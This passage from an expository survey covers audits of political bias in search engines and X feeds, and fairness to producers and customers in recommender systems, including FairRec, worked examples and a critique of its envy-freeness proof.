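In *Bias-Mitigating News Search with BiasRank*, Menzner and Leidner use a bias score that ignores political direction. A language model marks the biased sentences in a news article and rates how strong the bias is. The article's score is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1, the share of biased sentences and their mean strength. The score for a results page is the sum of its article scores, each divided by the same discount as in NDCG. The neutral page would score 0 and the partisan one would score high. But five attacks on the same party would score as high as a mixture of attacks on both, so anyone worried about political tilt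 would also need output bias.

Most search engines do not reveal the pool from which they select results. Kulshrestha and colleagues suggested estimating input bias from the unweighted average bias of the results shown, but this estimate can be badly wrong. If an engine picks 20 Republican posts from an evenly divided pool of thousands, the estimated input bias and the output bias are both −1, so the ranking bias appears to be zero. They also suggested averaging over thousands of results, which would help where an engine returns that many.

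Even on Twitter the pool was incomplete: the collected stream contained only 74.8 per cent of the tweets that appeared in the results. The researchers also computed input bias from all the tweets collected up to that point, while a results page reflects what people are posting at the time. Output bias for "dem debate" averaged 0.42 during the Republican debate and 0.61 during the Democratic one, but input bias changed much less. An engine that simply preferred recent posts would show a ranking bias whenever the conversation changed.

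### Matching the pool or splitting evenly

The pool of posts about Bernie Sanders had an input bias of 0.55. A results page with the same bias would have no ranking bias, but its posts would still come mostly from Democrats. An evenly split page would have a ranking bias of −0.55. Matching the pool resembles proportional attention, with the number of posts in place of relevance, so a campaign could shift the standard in its favour by posting more. An even split removes that advantage, but it gives a view that hardly anyone holds as much space as a common one.

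An audit of Google and Bing news search used an even split between supporting and opposing articles as its standard for unbiased results, partly because labelling the whole pool of articles would have cost too much. The auditors took 57 yes-or-no questions from ProCon.org, a website about public controversies, and asked crowd workers to read the top ten articles for each and label them as for, against, neutral or irrelevant. A results page's bias was the score of its supporting articles minus the score of its opposing ones. In the simplest version, each score was that side's share of the top ten, while other versions gave more weight to higher-ranked articles.

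The auditors objected that the earlier work judged tweets by their authors and web pages by their addresses, without analysing the content. They also insisted on leaving out irrelevant results, since a partisan article on another subject contains no information about the question. They made this second criticism of older measures of how rankings represent groups, but it applies equally to output bias, which counts every item that has a score.

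They also separated *stance*, meaning support for or opposition to a proposal, from ideology. In the United States, supporting legal abortion is a liberal position, while supporting the Cuba embargo is a conservative one. An engine could therefore return equal numbers of supporting and opposing articles overall and still lean liberal on most questions. The auditors found roughly this pattern. Neither engine leaned significantly towards "for" or "against", but both leaned significantly towards liberal positions.

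Without the pool of candidate results, the auditors could not tell whether the liberal lean came from the ranking or from what news outlets had published. Agreement between the crowd workers was only fair. The auditors' measure also gives zero both to ten neutral articles and to five articles for and five against, so opposing extremes still cancel out. They accepted that an even split makes no sense for a question with one correct answer, such as whether the Holocaust happened.

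Kulshrestha and colleagues built a Twitter search tool that puts Democratic and Republican results in separate lists, each in Twitter's original order. Readers decide how much of each list to read, so the designers don't have to choose a correct mix. The researchers did not test how people used the tool.

Another approach is to compare the same results against several standards. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, sent neutral queries to four search engines and two chatbots before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. For the European election, they counted how often headlines and web addresses mentioned each political family. On Google, the radical right's share of mentions was 32 percentage points above its previous election result, 30 above its share in the polls and 17 above its share of media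 coverage. It was also well above the share it would have had if all families had been mentioned equally.

Google therefore over-represented the radical right by every standard, but the size of the excess depended heavily on the standard used. Media coverage is probably the closest substitute for the hidden pool, and it accounts for a good part of the gap with the polls. In ChatGPT, the radical right appeared more often than its votes or polls would suggest, but not more often than in the media. Damião and colleagues did not measure whether mentions were favourable, so a headline warning against a far-right party counted the same as one praising it.

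### Pool and feed on X

The question of political bias also applies to social media feeds, which people see without typing a query. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, from 5 to 28 November 2024. A language model played the users, each with a fixed background and political outlook, and chose what to like and whom to follow. The audit covered both the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order, and the For You feed, which an algorithm selects.

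Right-leaning posts made up 14.9 per cent of the Following feed, and their share was 23 per cent higher in For You. Left-leaning posts made up 6.5 per cent of the Following feed, and their share did not change significantly in For You. The increase for right-leaning posts was about the same for left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, so it doesn't seem to result from showing people posts they agree with. For You also draws on accounts the user does not follow, so the comparison captures the change in the pool of posts together with the change in ranking, as Morosini and colleagues acknowledge. In the terms of the 2017 study, the comparison measures the difference between two output biases.

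*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (Prama, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) compared each party's share of the posts written by 436 German politicians in January 2025 with its share of those politicians' posts in the For You feeds of two test accounts. The far-right AfD wrote 15.2 per cent of the posts but had 37.9 per cent of the appearances in the feeds. The left-wing populist BSW wrote 1.4 per cent and had 10.6 per cent of the appearances, while the Social Democrats (SPD), who led the government, wrote 12.5 per cent and had 1 per cent.

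The study's design would have raised the BSW's share even under a neutral ranking, because X favours posts from followed accounts. The test accounts followed seven to nine politicians from each party, which meant seven of the 13 BSW accounts in the study but only eight of the 89 Green ones. The contrast between the AfD and the SPD is more reliable, because the test accounts followed similar fractions of each party's accounts, eight of 67 and nine of 71.

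AfD posts also attracted more likes and retweets, which recalls the popularity effect of 2015. Prama and colleagues estimated how often each post would appear given its likes, retweets, replies, quotes and views, and whether the test accounts followed its author. AfD posts still appeared about one more time per user than estimated, and BSW posts about four more times. But the model explained only 7 per cent of the variation in appearances, and 6 per cent without party as a factor. The researchers could not determine what caused the party differences, because X had not released the data its algorithm uses.

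## Fairness to producers and customers at once

A platform that always recommends the most relevant products serves its customers as well as its relevance scores allow. Patro and colleagues simulated such a platform, with 20 recommendations per customer, to measure how much exposure producers would get. An equal share for every producer would give any half of them 50 per cent of the exposure. On Google Local, which recommends nearby businesses, the less exposed half got 32 per cent when relevance was a business's rating divided by its distance from the customer, but only 5 per cent when a standard model predicted relevance from past ratings. On the music service Last.fm, where the model used play counts, the less exposed half got 11 per cent.

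When the researchers recommended whichever products people had seen least, exposure became nearly equal, but customers got worse recommendations. The researchers rejected equal exposure as too harsh, because it could spoil the recommendations and discourage producers from improving. They therefore proposed a minimum exposure for every producer, which they compare to a minimum wage, and wanted customers to share the resulting loss in recommendation quality fairly.

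### The floor and the limit on envy

The definitions come from fair division, the study of how to share things among people who may value them differently. If *m* customers each receive *k* recommendations, the platform has *mk* slots to share among *n* producers, each with one product. The largest minimum it could guarantee to all of them is the *maximin share* (MMS):

$$\mathrm{MMS} = \left\lfloor \frac{mk}{n} \right\rfloor$$

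The brackets mean rounding down. In general, a person's maximin share is what they could secure by dividing everything into as many bundles as there are people and receiving the worst one. Here every slot is worth the same to a producer, so the calculation is simple division.

For customers, the test is whether anyone would rather have somebody else's list. A platform can't always avoid such envy: if two people want one item, one of them must go without. FairRec aims for a weaker condition, *envy-freeness up to one item* (EF1). Let $V_u(A)$ be the total relevance to customer *u* of the products in list *A*. For every pair of customers *u* and *w*, the list $A_w$ must contain a product *p* such that

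$$V_u(A_u) \ge V_u(A_w \setminus \{p\}).$$

Customer *u* may prefer the other list, but not after losing the best product on it.

### Picking in turns

FairRec first makes as many copies of each product as the floor requires. Customers then take turns, in an arbitrary order, picking the most relevant product that is still available and not already on their list. This phase ends when the copies run out or when a customer finds nothing new to take. The second phase has no limit on copies, and picking continues from the next customer in the order until everyone has *k* products.

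Suppose three customers have two slots each, and all value products A, B, C and D at 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. Recommending each customer's top two products gives A and B three recommendations each and C and D none. With six slots and four producers, the maximin share is 1, so FairRec makes one copy of each product. In the first phase, customers 1, 2 and 3 take A, B and C in turn, which leaves D for customer 1. In the second phase, customers 2 and 3 fill their remaining slots with A.

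| Customer | First phase | Second phase | Total relevance | Share of best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, D | none | 1.0 | 59% |
| 2 | B | A | 1.7 | 100% |
| 3 | C | A | 1.2 | 71% |

A keeps its three recommendations and the other products have one each, so the producer of B has lost two. Customer 1 envies customer 2, but if A is removed from customer 2's list, that list is worth only 0.8 to customer 1, whose own list is worth 1.0. Every other pair passes the same test, so EF1 holds.

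### A theorem that is only partly true

Patro and colleagues state a theorem that, whenever *k* < *n* ≤ *mk*, FairRec gives each customer exactly *k* products and satisfies EF1 for all customers. It also gives every producer some exposure and at least *n* − *k* producers their maximin share. The maximin guarantee leaves out up to *k* producers because the first phase can stop early, when no new product is left for a customer. All copies of the products missing from that customer's list must already have been assigned, so only the producers on the list can fall below their maximin share.

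One step in the proof of EF1 wrongly states that no customer values another's second-phase products above their own. In the example, customer 1 receives nothing in that phase, while customer 2 receives A, which customer 1 values at 0.9. The same five researchers repeated the step in an extended version of the study, *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (Biswas, Patro and colleagues, 2022).

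EF1 holds in the example but not in general. In *I Will Have Order! Optimizing Orders for Fair Reviewer Assignment*, Payan and Zick (2021) described a case in which picking in turns violates it. Their case concerns assigning reviewers to papers, but it is also a valid run of FairRec with four customers, six products and three slots per customer. The maximin share is 2, so two copies of each product fill all the slots in the first phase. The customer who picks last values the products at 10, 3, 2, 1, almost 0 and 0, and gets those worth 3, 1 and almost 0. The second customer gets the products that the last customer values at 10, 3 and 2. Even without its best product, the last customer values that list at 5 and their own at about 4.

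The cause is the ban on duplicates. The usual proof relies on people preferring each of their picks to anything that others pick later. Here the last customer would have preferred a second copy of the product worth 3 but could not take it, and the second customer took a copy a round later. Payan and Zick repaired the method for reviewers by blocking any pick that would break EF1, which may leave some lists incomplete. They prove that their version fills every list if there are at least as many items as slots, but FairRec is meant for platforms with no more products than slots.

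The guarantee to producers does hold, and Biswas and colleagues improved it. If FairRec makes ℓ copies of each product, the share of producers who reach that floor is at least

$$1 - \frac{\ell}{m+1}.$$

With the full maximin share as the floor, this is a small gain, because at most *k* − 1 producers can fall below it, instead of *k*. On Google Local, with 11,172 customers, 855 businesses and 20 recommendations per customer, at most 19 businesses could fall below the floor. Halving the floor would lower that limit to nine.

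### Tests on Google Local and Last.fm

Patro and colleagues compared FairRec with four simpler methods, using lists of one to 20 products. The simpler methods recommended the most relevant products, random products, half of each, or the products with the least exposure so far. FairRec and the least-exposed method were best at bringing producers up to the minimum exposure. But the least-exposed and random methods gave customers much less relevant products, while FairRec's lists were nearly as relevant as the most relevant ones and caused little envy among customers. The mixed method was moderately good for customers and poor for producers.

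Much of the exposure needed for this came from popular producers. The researchers calculated the percentage of exposure that each producer lost compared with the most relevant lists, counted any gain as zero, and averaged the results. Under FairRec the average loss was up to 20 per cent. Lowering the floor reduced this loss and slightly improved the recommendations, but made exposure less equal. In the distance-based Google Local test, Biswas and colleagues report that setting the floor at half its full level left customers with 98.3 per cent of the best possible relevance and producers with an average loss of 3.8 per cent.

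The researchers measured average envy but did not count the pairs of customers who violated EF1, so the tests don't show how often the guarantee fails in practice. They also treated the predicted relevance as correct, and no customer saw the lists.

### A minimum wage close to the average

At 20 recommendations per customer, the full floor is 261 recommendations for each business on Google Local and two for each artist on Last.fm. The floors differ entirely because Google Local has more recommendation slots per producer. The formula does not include how much exposure a producer needs to earn a living, and two recommendations are unlikely to be enough for a musician.

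The comparison with a minimum wage is also misleading, because FairRec's full floor is the average exposure rounded down. On Google Local the average is 261.3, and once every business has its 261 recommendations, only 285 of the 223,440 slots remain. The full floor therefore nearly imposes the equal exposure that the researchers rejected as too harsh. On Last.fm about 7 per cent of the slots remain. A platform can choose a lower floor, but rounding down can then reduce it to zero. At 40 per cent of the full floor on Last.fm, FairRec makes no copies in the first phase and recommends the most relevant artists.

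The floor is the same for good and bad products. Biswas and colleagues defend this by arguing that predicted relevance may itself favour popular producers. They also tested floors that depend on ratings, where a five-star business got the full floor and one rated 3.2 got 60 per cent of it. Every business reached its floor, and customers kept nearly all of their relevance. Rating-based floors reward merit to some extent, but any bias in the ratings also affects the floors.

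Producers can gain exposure by duplicating their listings here too, as they can under equity of attention. With 856 listings instead of 855, the Google Local floor would still be 261, so a restaurant with a duplicate listing could expect another 261 recommendations. Biswas and colleagues suggest making exposure proportional to the number of products a producer offers, but this would not remove the incentive to duplicate.

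### Position and time

FairRec counts every slot equally. If the platform sorts each list in the earlier example by relevance, A is first in all three lists and B, C and D are each second once. If the first place gets two thirds of a customer's attention and the second gets one third, A gets six times as much attention as each of the others, although it has only three times as many recommendations.

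*TFROM* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2021) gives lower positions less weight, using the same discount as NDCG, and allows producers to have several products. It sets each producer an exposure target in proportion to either the number of its products or their total relevance. At first it treats this target as a maximum rather than a minimum, filling the lists one position at a time with the most relevant product whose producer would not exceed its target. If no product qualifies, it leaves the position empty and later fills it with a product from the least exposed producer.

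The researchers tested *TFROM* on flight bookings from the travel company Ctrip, Google Local data and Amazon reviews. Customers usually lost less than 10 per cent of recommendation quality. FairRec equalized exposure poorly when producers had several products, although in the Amazon data the researchers had created the producers by grouping products at random. *TFROM* has no guarantees equivalent to FairRec's.

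FairRec also computes everyone's recommendations at once, which suits a mass email better than a site where customers arrive one by one. Wu and colleagues designed a second version of their method for such sites. It tracks each producer's total exposure and the average quality of each customer's recommendations, and makes a new list at each request. In 2019, Gummadi, Biega and Chakraborty, with Tom Sühr and Meike Zehlike, had already studied fairness over repeated matches on a ride-hailing platform. Wu and colleagues summarize that study's aim as fairness in drivers' incomes and passengers' waiting times.

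### Large gaps between customers

Even when EF1 holds, one customer can get 59 per cent of the best possible relevance while another gets 100 per cent. The condition becomes stricter as lists grow, because a single product then makes up less of the total. With one recommendation each, every allocation satisfies it, because removing the only product leaves nothing to envy. *Two-Sided Fairness in Many-to-One Matching* (2025) notes the same problem when people each join a single team. Wu and colleagues instead aimed to give every customer the same NDCG, a criterion that directly measures how unevenly the loss is spread.

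Biswas and colleagues tried to reduce envy with a modified algorithm, FairRecPlus. After each round of picking, it looks for cycles of envy, such as two customers who each prefer the other's list, and swaps the lists so that everyone in the cycle is better off. It then reorders the customers so that those who envy others pick before the people they envy. In tests, this reduced average envy and changed little else. But looking for cycles could take a very long time on a large platform. For Google Local, by the researchers' worst-case formula, FairRecPlus would take over a billion times as many steps as FairRec.

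The new order can also make the result less fair. In the example, customer 3 has only C after the first round, so picks first in the second, but the only copy left is of D. The other two customers then complete their lists in the second phase, and each ends up with A and B. Customer 3's list is worth 0.4, or 24 per cent of the best possible. Even without A, customer 1's list would be worth 0.8 to customer 3, so EF1 fails. The published pseudocode leaves out the reordering between rounds. Without it, FairRecPlus gives the same lists as FairRec in this example.

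A different approach is to help the worst-off directly. In *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021) ordered the people on each side from worst-off to best-off and plotted the running total of their benefits, which gives a *generalized Lorenz curve*. One curve dominates another if it is never lower and is higher somewhere. The researchers call a set of rankings fair if every alternative that gives one side a dominating curve lowers the other side's curve at some point.

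FairRec's lists in the example fail this test if the platform may assign lists at random. The customers' totals of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.7 give a curve of 1.0, 2.2 and 3.9. If the platform assigned the same three lists at random, each customer's expected total would be 1.3, and the curve would be 1.3, 2.6 and 3.9. The producers' exposure would not change. One customer would still get the worst list in each draw, so the improvement matters most on a platform that people use repeatedly.

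To find fair rankings, Do and colleagues maximize a measure of welfare in which a gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off:

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i \in \text{customers}} \psi(u_i, \alpha_1) + \lambda \sum_{j \in \text{producers}} \psi(u_j, \alpha_2)$$

Here *u* is a customer's relevance or a producer's exposure, both weighted by position, and *λ* sets the balance between the two sides. The function *ψ* is $u^{\alpha}$ when *α* is positive, $\log u$ when *α* is zero, and $-u^{\alpha}$ when *α* is negative. A lower *α* gives more priority to the worst-off. They proved that the result is always fair by their definition when *λ* is between 0 and 1 and both values of *α* are below 1. In tests on music and friend recommendations, the method helped the worst-off with less loss of total benefit than earlier approaches. It doesn't guarantee any producer a fixed minimum, and the platform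 has to choose *λ* and both values of *α*.

### Exposure to the right customers

A producer gains little from being shown to customers who have no interest in the product. In *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, Saito and Joachims (2022) therefore replaced exposure with *impact*, which in their main version is exposure multiplied by the product's relevance to the customer who sees it. They point out that a job site could give women and men equal exposure but show the men to employers with well-paid jobs and the women to those with badly paid ones.

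The definition of fairness has two conditions. No product should gain impact by taking over another product's positions, and none should do worse than it would under a random order. In one example, two customers each see one of two products. Customer 1 values the products at 0.8 and 0.3, and customer 2 values them at 0.5 and 0.4.

| Method | Impact of product 1 | Impact of product 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
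| Most relevant product | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Exposure in proportion to relevance | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Random choice | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| FairRec, customer 1 picks first | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| FairRec, customer 2 picks first | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Proportional exposure leaves product 2 worse off than random choice would. FairRec meets its guaranteed minimum by giving each product exactly one recommendation, whichever customer picks first. But if customer 2 picks first, both products do worse than under random choice, and this arbitrary order hurts everyone except customer 2.

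Saito and Joachims choose the rankings that maximize the product of all the impacts, a standard objective in fair division called *Nash social welfare*. Here it gives the same result as FairRec with customer 1 first, and meets both conditions. Because the rankings can be random, the method can share out fractions of a position and doesn't need the weaker conditions EF1 and MMS. In their tests it left almost no envy among products, even with errors in the relevance scores. But it counts customers' benefits only as a total, so it doesn't protect individual customers as FairRec was meant to.

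If producers care who sees their products, both sides have preferences. *Two-Sided Fairness in Many-to-One Matching* describes a 2021 proposal by Freeman and others to require EF1 on both sides when everyone can have several matches. It also describes a 2024 result by Igarashi and others on assigning people to teams. It may be impossible to satisfy EF1 for the teams while ensuring that nobody misses a place on a team that would prefer them to a current member. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case. *Fairness and Efficiency in Two-Sided Matching Markets* (2025), which cites FairRec, studies the assignment of teaching assistants to courses. It applies an envy test to one side and maximizes total benefit on the other, but most of its algorithms work only if no two assistants have the same grade in a course.
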